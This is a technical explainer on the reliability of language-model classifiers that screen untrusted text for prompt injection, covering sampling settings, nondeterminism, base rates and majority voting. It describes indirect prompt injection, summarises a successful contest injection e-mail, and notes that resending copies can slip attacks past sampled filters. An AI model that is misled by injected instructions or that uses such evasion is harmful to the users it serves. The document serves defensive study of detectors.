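# Reliability of Language-Model Classifiers of Untrusted Content: Sampling, Voting and Missing Verdicts

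## What a language-model classifier of untrusted text does

A language-model classifier of untrusted content uses a language model to sort texts into harmful and harmless before a person or another program acts on them. Untrusted content is text that comes from a source the operator does not control and may be intended to cause harm, such as a web page, the output of a software tool, a phishing mail or a post awaiting moderation. These classifiers have become more important because of assistants that read on a user's behalf. Such assistants receive instructions and the material they read as one stream of text, so a sentence that an outsider plants in an e-mail can work as a command, an attack that security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, describes a separate detector as the easiest defence to deploy because it requires no change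 to the assistant or its underlying model.

Like all classifiers, these make mistakes, but many of them can also label the same text differently on two occasions.

### From arrival to decision

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest, held between December 2024 and April 2025, in which 839 people tried to trick a simulated e-mail assistant into sending a message that its user had not asked for. One successful entry reads like a note from a harried friend. The sender asks whether the recipient has sent a certain confirmation yet, mentions a tool for sending it, and offers pizza and beer in return. Suppose that a user with this e-mail in their inbox asks the assistant to summarize the latest mail. A classifier checks the e-mail before the assistant reads it.

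The operator's program first places the e-mail inside a prompt that states the policy. In the contest's first phase, the policy stated that corporate mail often contains instructions and questions for the user, that these are generally safe, and that the model should look for text meant to alter the assistant's summarising task. The prompt then specified the output as a short JSON record with a decision field (INJECTION or CLEAN) and an analysis field. A call is one request to a model to label one text.

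The model produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling step then picks one. In an invented example, the probabilities at the decision field are 0.7 for the token that begins INJECTION and 0.3 for the one that begins CLEAN. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of one, three calls in ten would come out CLEAN. At zero, the program takes the most likely token, although in practice calls can still differ. The contest organisers saw this variation in the assistant rather than the classifier. One of their models, Phi-3, repeated itself when it always took the most likely token, so they sampled with a fixed random seed. Phi-3's answers still varied, so they let participants resubmit the same e-mail without penalty.

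The order of the fields also matters, since each token depends on the tokens before it. The first-phase prompt put the decision before the analysis, so unless the model wrote something before the record, its analysis could only justify a label it had already written. The second-phase prompt reversed the order, but the organisers rewrote the policy at the same time, so their results cannot isolate the effect of field order.

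The model returns text, and a parser has to extract a verdict from it, either "flag" or "pass". Parsing rules can be crude. *DecipherGuard* (2025) counts a prompt as unsafe if the word "unsafe" appears in the first line that Llama Guard, a moderation model, generates. Some calls yield no verdict, because the output breaks off, contains neither label or never arrives. In a test of local models, *CourtGuard* (Wu and Maslowski, 2025) calculated one model's percentages without the 28 prompts that failed to run. A live mail filter can't leave out failed calls in this way, because it has to either deliver each e-mail to the assistant or withhold it.

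If the operator makes several calls on the e-mail, each valid verdict counts as a vote, and a flagging threshold sets how many "flag" votes are needed to stop the e-mail. If five calls return three flags, one pass and one unreadable answer, a threshold of three stops the e-mail, but a threshold of four lets it through.

Finally, the system acts on the decision. In the deployments that Liu describes, it either drops the flagged text or halts the task and asks a human. A false alarm can therefore disrupt legitimate work. PIGuard, a detector often used in comparisons, gave the harmless tool output "Password updated." an injection score of 1.00, which would have ended an ordinary banking task. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, add that a block at the gateway is final, whereas a user can sometimes get past a chatbot's mistaken refusal by rephrasing.

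### Three designs

Designs differ in where the verdict comes from, and that determines whether asking again can change it.

A small trained classifier reads the text in one pass and returns a score, typically between 0 and 1. It has no sampling step, so the same text gets the same score every time, apart from rounding differences. Most of the fifteen detectors that Liu tested on agents' tool outputs are of this kind, and all but one have fewer than 600 million parameters. The operator must choose a cut-off to turn the score into a verdict. *DecipherGuard* applies the conventional cut-off of 0.5 to scores from Perspective API, a toxicity-rating service, and for another detector it picks the cut-off that flags about 1% of a set of safe prompts.

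A guard model is a language model trained to emit a safety label as a token. *Llama Guard* (2023) established the pattern of writing the policy's categories into the prompt, which lets an operator change the policy without retraining the model. An operator can also use the token probabilities instead of sampling a label. *Granite Guardian* (2024) describes a model whose first token is "Yes" (unsafe) or "No" (safe). Its developers add up the probabilities of all variants of "Yes" among the most likely tokens at that position, then do the same for "No". If the sums were 0.70 and 0.25, the unsafe share would be 0.70/(0.70 + 0.25), or about 0.74. This score gives an operator more information from one call than a sampled label, which might change on the next call.

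The number a classifier gives may not be a reliable probability. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compares how well guard models moderate prompts and responses, using the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe texts caught with the share of flags that are right. WildGuard scored 84.83 and Qwen3Guard 82.75, close to the 84.91 of the paper's own model, but their probabilities were further from the true labels than that model's were.

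The third design uses a general-purpose model that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against prompts that push models to break their safety rules, describes a shift from models that judged immediately to models that analyse first. According to the survey, the newer models give clearer explanations but need much more computation.

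Reasoning also changes what the token probabilities mean. Write x for the text and r for one possible chain of reasoning. The chance that a call ends in "flag" is

P(flag | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(flag | x, r), summed over all chains r.

Each call samples only one chain of reasoning r, and the verdict is usually settled by the end of that chain. The probability at the verdict token therefore tends to be near 0 or 1, even when another chain would have led to the opposite verdict. To estimate the left-hand side, the operator has to call the model repeatedly and count the verdicts, so repeated calls and votes matter most for this design.

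Operators can also chain designs. *PGuard* (2026) describes a cascade in which a scorer that needs little compute checks all traffic and passes only flagged content to a reasoning model. The reasoning model can correct the scorer's false alarms but not its missed attacks, because it never receives unflagged content.

### Measuring the errors

Two rates describe how well any of these designs separates harmful texts from harmless ones. The detection rate is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, as Wu and Maslowski's experiment shows. They ran three general models with the same instructions, at temperature zero, on 5,000 e-mails from the contest and on 330 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks.

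| Model | Contest e-mails flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12b | 95.7% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3.3-8B | 59.8% | 9.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | 17.4% | 0.9% |

Gemma has a high detection rate, but it also flags many harmless prompts, as the right-hand column shows. Those prompts were deliberately difficult, so ordinary mail would cause fewer false alarms. The experimenters had tuned the wording only on Gemma.

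What an operator experiences day to day depends on a further quantity, the prevalence, which is the share of all incoming texts that are harmful. Consider an invented stream of 100,000 texts of which 1% are harmful, and a classifier with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful texts and misses 100. It also flags 2% of the 99,000 harmless ones, which makes 1,980 false alarms. Of the 2,880 flagged texts only 900 deserve it, a precision of 31%. In general, with prevalence π, detection rate D and false-alarm rate F,

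precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

The same classifier on other streams of 100,000 texts gives:

| Prevalence | Correct flags | Missed attacks | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 83% |
| 1% | 900 | 100 | 1,980 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 1,998 | 4% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Overlooking how precision depends on prevalence is the base-rate fallacy, which *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) traces to work by Maya Bar-Hillel in 1980. Published tests make this mistake easy because their test sets often contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless texts. One detector that Shire and Kim trained had an F1 score above 0.98 on such a set, but they calculate that its precision would fall from 0.893 when one text in ten is an attack to 0.070 when one in a thousand is.

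When attacks are rare, the main way to raise precision is to lower the false-alarm rate. For a hypothetical deployment with a 90% detection rate, *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) calculates a precision of 8.3% at a prevalence of 0.1% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% raises precision to 47.4%, while raising the detection rate to 100% instead would increase it only to about 9%.

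The organisers of the e-mail contest replayed 25,323 first-phase attacks that had made the assistant send mail. Their language-model judge caught 99.4% of them, and a text classifier caught 60.4%. On 1,000 real business e-mails from Enron, the judge raised false alarms on 5.0% and the text classifier on none. If 1% of incoming mail were harmful, those rates would give the judge a precision of about 17%. The text classifier's zero alarms in 1,000 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to roughly 0.3%, so its precision would be 67% or better. The comparison is rough because the text classifier may not have run at the same cut-off in both tests, but the judge's low precision might make an operator hesitate to use it despite its much higher catch rate.

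Precision also depends on the kind of harmless text. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors that look for signs of attack in records of an agent's actions. With 2% of the records attacked, one detector's precision was 0.117 when the other records were all plainly benign and 0.039 when they were all hard cases.

### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

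A detection rate of 90% can describe two very different classifiers. The first has a 90% chance of flagging any harmful text on each call, independently of earlier calls. The second always flags the same 90% of harmful texts and never flags the other 10%. On a single pass through the invented stream, both miss about 100 attacks. If the operator calls the classifier three times per text and takes the majority verdict, the first catches 97.2% of attacks and misses about 28, while the second still misses about 100.

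False alarms behave the same way. If each call has an independent 2% chance of flagging a harmless text, a majority vote of three calls cuts false alarms from 1,980 to about 117 and raises precision from 31% to 89%. If the false alarms always fall on the same 1,980 texts, voting removes none of them, and the operator still pays for three times as many calls.

A real classifier's errors are partly random and partly consistent, so the useful quantity is the chance p that one call flags a particular text. Voting over repeated calls reduces the randomness and favours the more frequent verdict for that text, whether or not it is correct. If a harmful text has p = 0.9, voting makes a flag more likely, but if p = 0.3, a majority vote of three lowers the chance of a flag to about 22%.

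There is good evidence that many errors are systematic. Shire and Kim ran one of their trained classifiers on 1,472 harmless prompts about security topics. It scored 62.8% of them at 0.1 or below but confidently flagged 32.1%, scoring them at 0.9 or above. Raising the cut-off moderately would not clear those prompts. The classifier has no sampling step, so running it again would return the same scores.

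A classifier's policy can cause such errors. Liu asked a general model, Qwen2.5-7B, whether a text tried to make the assistant do something the user had not requested. The test used injections in e-mails, tables and code answers. With the cut-off set for 1% false alarms, the model detected 61% to 69% of attacks planted in code but only 1% of those that changed the form of the assistant's answer, for instance by demanding it in an encoded script. The question was about actions, which may explain part of the gap, but Liu did not test other wordings. Repeating the same question is unlikely to fix the problem.

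### Why labelled texts come first

To choose a temperature, number of calls, flagging threshold or deadline, an operator needs to run the model several times on each of a set of texts whose true labels are known. Without the true labels, repeated calls cannot reveal an error that the model makes every time, because its answers are all the same. With only one call per text, the operator can see which answers are wrong but not whether the model would make the same error on every call.

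Test data is hard to label accurately. Abdelnabi and colleagues could be certain that an e-mail was an injection if it had triggered the assistant's sending tool. But participants also sent innocuous e-mails to probe the defences, so they used a language model to label most of the other first-phase entries. It marked 104,583 as injections, 9,452 as harmless and 23,911 as unclear. Wu and Maslowski counted every contest e-mail in their sample as an attack, which probably made their measured detection rates somewhat too low. Liu avoided the problem by running identical tool calls with and without a planted attack and labelling any output that changed as injected.

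The texts must also resemble the operator's own traffic. With the cut-off set for 1% false alarms in each test, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in BIPIA, a collection of e-mails, tables and code answers much like PIGuard's training data. It caught 2.1% in AgentDojo, where the attacks are in a simulated assistant's tool outputs.

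## Choosing temperature and other sampling settings

An operator with a labelled test set can measure how sampling settings change a classifier's errors. The usual first step is to set the temperature to zero, because it is hard to justify a filter that blocks an e-mail one day and delivers an identical one the next. This removes most of the disagreement between repeated calls, but it does not reduce the model's underlying uncertainty about a borderline text.

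### What temperature does to a verdict

The token probabilities come from raw scores called logits. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p, and the temperature T divides the logits first:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T), summed over all tokens j.

Suppose that only two tokens, "flag" and "pass", have any real chance. The odds of a flag at temperature T are then the odds at temperature 1 raised to the power 1/T. A flag probability of 0.6 means odds of 1.5 to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the odds become 1.5² = 2.25, which is a probability of 0.69. At zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the likeliest token, a procedure known as greedy decoding. Three invented texts show the effect:

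| Temperature | Text A | Text B | Text C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | above 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 0 | always flag | always flag | always pass |

Suppose also that the 0.6 is accurate, so that 60 of every 100 texts like A are harmful. One call per text at temperature 1 flags about 36 of the 60 harmful texts and 24 of the 40 harmless ones. At temperature 0 the classifier flags all 100, which catches every harmful text but raises 40 false alarms. More of the labels are right overall (60 instead of 52), because greedy decoding always picks the more probable label. But a flag is no more trustworthy, since 60% of the flagged texts are harmful in both cases, and at temperature 0 the output no longer distinguishes text A from text B.

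Greedy decoding amounts to flagging content when the model gives the attack label a probability above 0.5. If attacks are rare and false alarms are a serious problem, the operator may want a higher cut-off, but can't set one using greedy labels alone.

This calculation applies to a model that writes its label first. When a model reasons before its verdict, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and choosing the most likely token at each step may not produce the most common verdict. For example, a model might begin its analysis in one of three ways. One opening has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to "pass". The other two have a probability of 0.3 each and always lead to "flag". At temperature 1, the model flags the text in 60% of calls. Greedy decoding always chooses the most likely opening, so it passes the text every time. The share of flags is 53% at a temperature of 0.5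 and 43% at 0.3, so a majority vote over many calls would flag the text at 0.5 and pass it at 0.3.

### Top-p and seeds

Top-p sampling discards unlikely tokens before the draw. The decoder ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales that group to sum to one. If "flag" has a probability of 0.95 and "pass" 0.05, a top-p of 0.9 leaves only "flag", so fifty calls to the model would all return "flag". With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the same setting keeps both labels and leaves their probabilities unchanged.

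A seed is the starting number for the pseudo-random sequence that the decoder draws from. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in the tutorial *The Token Not Taken* that a sampled call repeats exactly if the seed, model, input, decoding procedure and numerical environment all stay the same. Fixing the seed makes a label repeatable but no more likely to be right. For text A, about four seeds in ten produce a "pass", and every later call with one of those seeds produces it again. Calls counted as separate votes therefore need different seeds. Hydari and Iqbal add that on a hosted service, a seed usually can't remove the variation that comes from the server.

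### Why calls at temperature zero still differ

That remaining variation starts with rounding. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the sum. For example, if it keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

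A model's logits result from a huge number of such additions. Servers process several requests together in a batch to use a graphics processor (GPU) efficiently, and the order of the additions can depend on what else is in the batch. The same e-mail may therefore get slightly different logits at busy and quiet hours. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) suggests two other possible causes of this variation. Some models send each token through a few of many specialised subnetworks, and the choice of subnetwork can depend on the other requests in the batch. Providers may also run one model on several hardware revisions.

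*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the token probabilities vary. The researchers ran four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four types of processor, in batches of 2 to 16 requests. They ran each test question 50 times, batched with other randomly chosen questions, and compared probabilities only up to the point where the generated texts diverged. Among the ten most likely tokens at each position, about 90% changed by less than 0.01 percentage points over the 50 runs, but most of those tokens had probabilities of almost zero. Tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably (the paper's abstract gives a wider range, 0.1 to 0.9), and the pattern was similar for every model and processor.

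The band follows from the softmax formula. The logits moved by similar amounts everywhere, but the same shift changes a probability near 0.5 more than one near 0 or 1. With two competing tokens, the slope of the probability p with respect to the gap between their logits is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. If rounding shifts the gap by 0.1, p changes by about 0.025 in the first case and about 0.001 in the second.

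Rounding reverses a greedy choice only if it closes the logit gap between the top two tokens. That gap is about 0.41 when their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, but only 0.04 when they are 0.51 and 0.49, so a shift of 0.1 could reverse the choice only in the second case. A model that writes its label first should therefore change its greedy verdict only on texts that are almost exactly tied. A model that reasons first makes hundreds of token choices, and a reversal at one early near-tie can change the rest of the analysis. Fu and colleagues also expect shorter answers to be affected less, although they didn't count changed answers.

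They also argue that rounding matters at higher temperatures because it shifts the probabilities the decoder samples from. For verdicts, this effect is small compared with the effect of sampling. Two calls on a text with a flag probability of 0.60 disagree 48% of the time. If rounding moved the probability to 0.65, an unusually large shift, they would still disagree 45.5% of the time.

An operator who runs the server can suppress most of this variation. One method is to use batch-invariant routines, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch contains but give up some of the flexibility that makes GPUs fast. Another is to compute with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which this made outputs more stable, but storing the parameters at that precision doubles the memory they take, from about 24 to 48 gigabytes for a model with 12 billion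 parameters. Smaller batches also help, since the variation grew with batch size in their tests, but then each processor handles fewer e-mails. These methods don't make a near-tied text easier to classify, and they are easiest to justify where someone must be able to reproduce a disputed decision exactly.

### How often verdicts change

Most measurements of repeated calls come from models that judge other models' answers, and researchers define disagreement in different ways. If a classifier flags a text on 90% of calls, one call in ten goes against the majority, two calls picked at random disagree 18% of the time, and there is a 41% chance that five calls do not all agree. Published studies call each of these quantities a flip rate, so their percentages are not comparable.

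Ayyagari measured the share of pairs of runs that disagree. Four commercial models served as judges, each making every judgment ten times at temperature zero. All ran on one cloud platform, and their versions were held constant. On the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2 prompt collections, the judges compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer. On MT-Bench, they scored each answer from 1 to 10, and a flip there means a change in which of two models scored higher. The MT-Bench column covers the first turn of each conversation.

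| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 0.74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 5.39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 12.15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed | 14.71% |

Haiku was almost deterministic, although it ran on the same platform as the other models. Ayyagari did not isolate the causes of the flips, so the experiment doesn't show why. If the platform sometimes returned stored answers to repeated requests, the true flip rates are higher than the measured ones. The newer Sonnet version changed its verdict less often than the older one on Arena-Hard but more often on MT-Bench, so an operator can't assume that a model update will leave the flip rate unchanged.

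The flips were unevenly distributed, which the averages don't show. Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the remaining 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, and only a quarter of these comparisons had a single dissenting run. Some verdicts were therefore close to a coin flip even at temperature zero. The flips had little effect on the totals, since no judge reversed its overall verdict on whether a candidate beat the reference. Similarly, a filter's detection rate on a large test set could look steady from run to run while its verdicts on individual e-mails change.

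Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, compared temperatures directly by having two small OpenAI models choose the better of two answers on 29 tasks. The models repeated each task 50 times at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature 0. The flip rate is the share of trials that went against the majority.

| Judge | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
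| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

At temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven of the 29 tasks, and on one it split evenly. These figures probably overstate the effect of chance. Yagubyan shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, which can itself change a verdict. The answers were also deliberately close in quality, which makes disagreement more likely than on typical mail, where most texts are plainly harmless.

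Yagubyan then drew smaller samples from the 50 trials at temperature 1 to see how many trials a majority vote needs to match the 50-trial verdict. A single trial matched it 86.6% of the time, three trials about 90%, and 11 trials 95%. These are averages, and the tasks varied widely. Three trials were enough to reach 95% on the 14 most stable tasks, but on the hardest of the other 15, even 50 trials were not enough. These percentages measure agreement with the judge's own 50-trial verdict, and Yagubyan did not check whether that verdict was correct.

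The evidence closest to a safety decision comes from *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026), which studied whether chatbots refuse harmful requests. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 such requests with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and another model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. At temperature 0, the label changed at least once across the five seeds for 7.8% of requests, averaged over the models. This share rose to 13.9% at 0.3, 16.8% at 0.7 and 19.4% at 1, so about half of the increase came by 0.3. Operators who choose a low but non-zero temperature for consistency may get less of it than they expect.

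Some of these flips came from the labelling model, which ran at its default temperature of 1. Larsen found 154 requests for which Qwen 2.5 gave five character-for-character identical replies at temperature 0. The labeller still gave mixed labels to nine of these sets, which make up at least a ninth of that model's flips at temperature 0. Using fewer categories also reduced flips. Pooled over all temperatures, 24.9% of requests changed label, compared with 17.8% when partial answers were counted as compliance and 11.4% when they were counted as refusals. A classifier with a third label such as "suspicious" would probably change its label more often than one with two.

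Larsen's results for Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models, also suggest that unclear policies cause instability that no temperature setting will fix. For 89% of the requests involving copyright, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. According to Larsen, this is because training gives the model clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing copyrighted text counts as harm.

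*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results that seem to contradict all this, but its instability measure mixes chance with a preference for the first or second position. Two Qwen3 models compared pairs of answers to 650 questions at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, and the paper measured how often a verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. This measure hardly changed with temperature. For the smaller model, it stayed between 0.123 and 0.133 on the easier comparisons and between 0.378 and 0.379 on the harder ones.

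Added randomness can leave such a measure unchanged. Suppose a judge steadily prefers one answer on half of the pairs and always picks whichever answer comes first on the other half. Without randomness, swapping the answers changes the verdict on none of the first half and all of the second, an average of 0.5. If each call departs from its usual verdict 10% of the time, the two rates become 0.18 and 0.82, and the average is still 0.5. The changes cancel completely only when the two groups are the same size. On the easier comparisons, most pairs were stable, so extra randomness should have raised the measure. It stayed flat, which suggests that these two models had little randomness in their verdicts at any of the temperatures. An operator's model may behave the same way, and a few repeated calls on borderline texts will show whether it does.

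### One greedy call or several sampled calls

Greedy decoding, which doesn't sample, takes one request per item, while a vote takes several. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, compared the two on a task with known answers. Three open models labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with the article they summarised. Each model did one greedy run and three sampled runs, and the majority label from the sampled runs was its vote. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the share of consistent summaries labelled correctly and the share of inconsistent summaries labelled correctly. The ± figure is the standard deviation between runs.

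| Model | One sampled run | Greedy | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1 ± 2.06 | 58.4 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 69.8 ± 0.50 | 69.3 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 79.4 ± 0.32 | 79.2 | 80.6 |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off (greedy decoding) hurts performance. Their evidence is thin, because the losses of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the ordinary spread between runs. The lack of any gain is more informative, because a model that writes its label first and is right more often than not should do better when it always takes its likelier label. Two of the three models are reasoning models, however, and their likeliest chain of reasoning may not end in their most common verdict.

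Taking the majority of three runs raised balanced accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points over the average single run. Qwen3 gained the least, and its verdicts also varied least across runs, as expected if a vote can only correct errors that vary. Balanced accuracy combines both kinds of error, so a gain of 2.5 points could come from a detection rate 5 points higher or a false-alarm rate 5 points lower. When attacks are rare, only the lower false-alarm rate would raise a mail filter's precision much.

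Greedy decoding can also trap a model in repetition. Ayyagari suspects this happened in a pilot run where one judge, given very little room to reason, hit the output limit before giving about 24% of its verdicts.

A single sampled call is the hardest option to recommend for a filter. Its verdict includes randomness that a vote would average out, and a sender can benefit from resending the same text. If each call flags an attack with a probability of 0.6, at least one of five identical copies gets through 92% of the time. Larsen calculated something similar for chatbots. Among requests that a model had answered in full at least once in 20 attempts, the median expected number of tries before a full answer was two. With greedy decoding, identical copies nearly always get the same verdict, so if the classifier misses an attack, all the copies will usually get through.

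One greedy call is a sensible default for a model that writes its label first, though a call that returns the label's probability is better. A sampled vote can help more when a model reasons first and often gives different labels for the same input, provided that voting reduces the kind of error that matters to the operator on the labelled test set.

### Settings for auditing, scoring and voting

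To reconstruct a particular decision, an auditor needs the exact prompt, the model version and all the settings, and the original call must have been greedy or used a recorded seed. Even a greedy call may produce a different output when repeated, so the operator should also store the original output as the record of the decision.

An auditor who wants to estimate error rates should instead copy the live settings and call the model repeatedly on each text. If a filter runs at temperature 1, testing it at temperature 0 measures a different classifier from the one in use. The test would reliably flag text A, for example, while the live filter lets 40% of copies through. The number of repetitions needed also depends on the temperature. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority of five for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

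If a model writes its label first, the operator can get a score by reading the label's probability from one call at temperature 1 with top-p switched off. At temperature 0.5, text A might score 0.69 instead of 0.60 if the software reports probabilities after applying the temperature. If a model reasons first, the score is the share of repeated sampled calls that flag the text, which is a rough estimate when there are few calls. If the true share is 0.6, the standard error is about 0.15 with ten independent calls and 0.07 with fifty. Greedy calls are useless here because nearly all of them would return the same label.

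Voting needs calls that can differ, so the temperature must be above zero, each call needs a new seed, and top-p must be high enough that the minority verdict can still be sampled. Yagubyan recommends at least ten trials at temperature 0, but the curve behind that advice came from trials at temperature 1. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini differed from its majority answer in only 2.8% of trials, so on most tasks the other nine calls would have repeated the first. A higher temperature makes the votes more varied but can make each one less accurate, and none of these experiments identifies the best balance. An operator can look for it by running the labelled texts at 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 and comparing the detection and false-alarm rates of the whole vote, since the best temperature for a single call may not be the best for a majority vote.

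## How many times to ask the same model

Each extra call costs about as much as the first, so an operator needs to know how much it improves accuracy. The gain is often below one percentage point because a model tends to repeat its mistakes, although in theory a few extra votes can remove nearly all of a classifier's errors. An operator can find out which case is closer to their own by calling the model twice on each labelled text.

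### Independent votes

Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) describes the ideal case. Suppose each vote is correct with the same probability p, regardless of the other votes. As the number of votes grows, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% if p is above one half, but steadily falls if p is below one half.

The accuracy of the majority follows from counting. One particular set of j votes is correct, and the other n − j wrong, with probability p^j (1 − p)^(n − j). There are C(n, j) ways to choose which j votes are correct. For an odd n, the majority is correct when j is at least (n + 1)/2, so

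P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over j from (n + 1)/2 to n.

If a classifier flags a harmful text with probability 0.9 on each vote, and the votes are independent, then all five of five votes are correct with probability 0.590, exactly four with probability 0.328 and exactly three with probability 0.073. These probabilities sum to 0.991, so a majority vote of five raises the detection rate from 90% to 99.1%.

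Shteingart, Marom and colleagues (2020), in *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, prove the theorem by asking what two more votes can change. They matter only if the existing votes are split as evenly as possible. Two correct votes then rescue a majority that was wrong by one vote, and two wrong votes spoil one that was right by one vote. With n = 2m + 1 existing votes, the net gain is

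C(n, m) · [p(1 − p)]^(m + 1) · (2p − 1).

The last factor is positive when p is above one half, so accuracy keeps rising, but by less each time. At p = 0.9, going from one vote to three adds 7.2 points, from three to five adds 1.9, and from five to seven adds 0.6. Adding just one vote to an odd number doesn't help if a coin toss settles ties, so four votes are exactly as accurate as three.

### Texts with different chances

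The theorem assumes that every text is equally hard. Suppose instead that 90% of harmful texts are easy, with a 0.99 chance of being flagged on each call, and the other 10% are hard, with a 0.09 chance. A single call still catches 90% of harmful texts on average (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.90), but a majority vote over five calls catches only 90.1%. Voting raises detection of the easy texts from 99% to nearly 100% and lowers detection of the hard ones from 9% to 0.6%.

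Voting helps on texts that the model usually gets right and hurts on the others:

| Chance that one call is correct | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.97% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 24.7% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% |

The overall result depends on how many texts are above and below 50%, and how far. Texts near 50% change slowly as votes are added. Eleven votes bring a text at 90% close to 100% but leave a text at 40% well above 0%.

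These different speeds can make accuracy rise and then fall as votes are added. In *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, Yi Liu (2026) works out every shape the curve can take. In one example from the paper, a single call has a 0.8 probability of being right on 60% of the items and a 0.3 probability on the other 40%, so it is right 60% of the time overall. By our arithmetic, accuracy rises to 62.4% with three votes and 63.0% with five, then drops to 62.4% with eleven and falls back towards 60% as more are added. Accuracy on the 0.8 items rises early and then levels off, while accuracy on the 0.3 items keeps falling for longer because 0.3 is closer to one half.

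This happens with real models too. Liu cites a 2024 experiment in which GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice physics questions rose and then fell with more calls, and another in which GPT-4-Turbo, acting as a judge, became slightly less accurate with more votes. Both models are old, but the cause is that some questions are harder for a model than others, which is also true for newer models.

A single number summarises that spread. The error correlation ρ is the degree to which votes are wrong on the same texts. If q is the chance of a correct verdict on a text and μ is its average over all texts, then

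ρ = variance of q / [μ(1 − μ)].

The error correlation is 0 when all texts are equally hard and 1 when the classifier is always right on some texts and always wrong on the rest. It is 0.81 for the two-group classifier above.

### Measuring the gain with two calls

Measuring q for every text would take dozens of calls per text. Yi Liu (2026), in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference*, shows that two calls per labelled text already limit how much voting can help. The operator sorts the texts into those with two correct verdicts, one correct verdict and none, and computes two quantities:

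μ = share with both correct + half the share with exactly one correct

ν = share with both correct

The average chance of a correct verdict is μ. Two independent calls are both correct with probability q², so ν is the average of q², which statisticians call the second moment. A majority of three is correct with probability 3q² − 2q³. Two calls therefore supply everything except the average of q³. Because q must lie between 0 and 1, that average can't take just any value once μ and ν are known, and its smallest and largest possible values give the bounds on the accuracy of three votes:

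lowest = ν + 2(μ − ν)² / (1 − μ)

highest = 3ν − 2ν² / μ

Here are two invented classifiers, each tested on 1,000 texts. The variable one often changes its verdict, and the steady one seldom does.

| | Variable classifier | Steady classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Both verdicts correct | 840 | 880 |
| Exactly one correct | 120 | 40 |
| Neither correct | 40 | 80 |
| Accuracy of one call | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of a majority of three | 91.2% to 95.2% | 88.8% to 91.9% |
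| Accuracy of very many votes | 84.2% to 100% | 86.0% to 94.0% |

For the variable classifier, μ is 0.84 + 0.06 = 0.90 and ν is 0.84. The lowest three-vote accuracy is 0.84 + 2 × 0.06² / 0.10 = 0.912, and the highest is 2.52 − 2 × 0.84² / 0.90 = 0.952.

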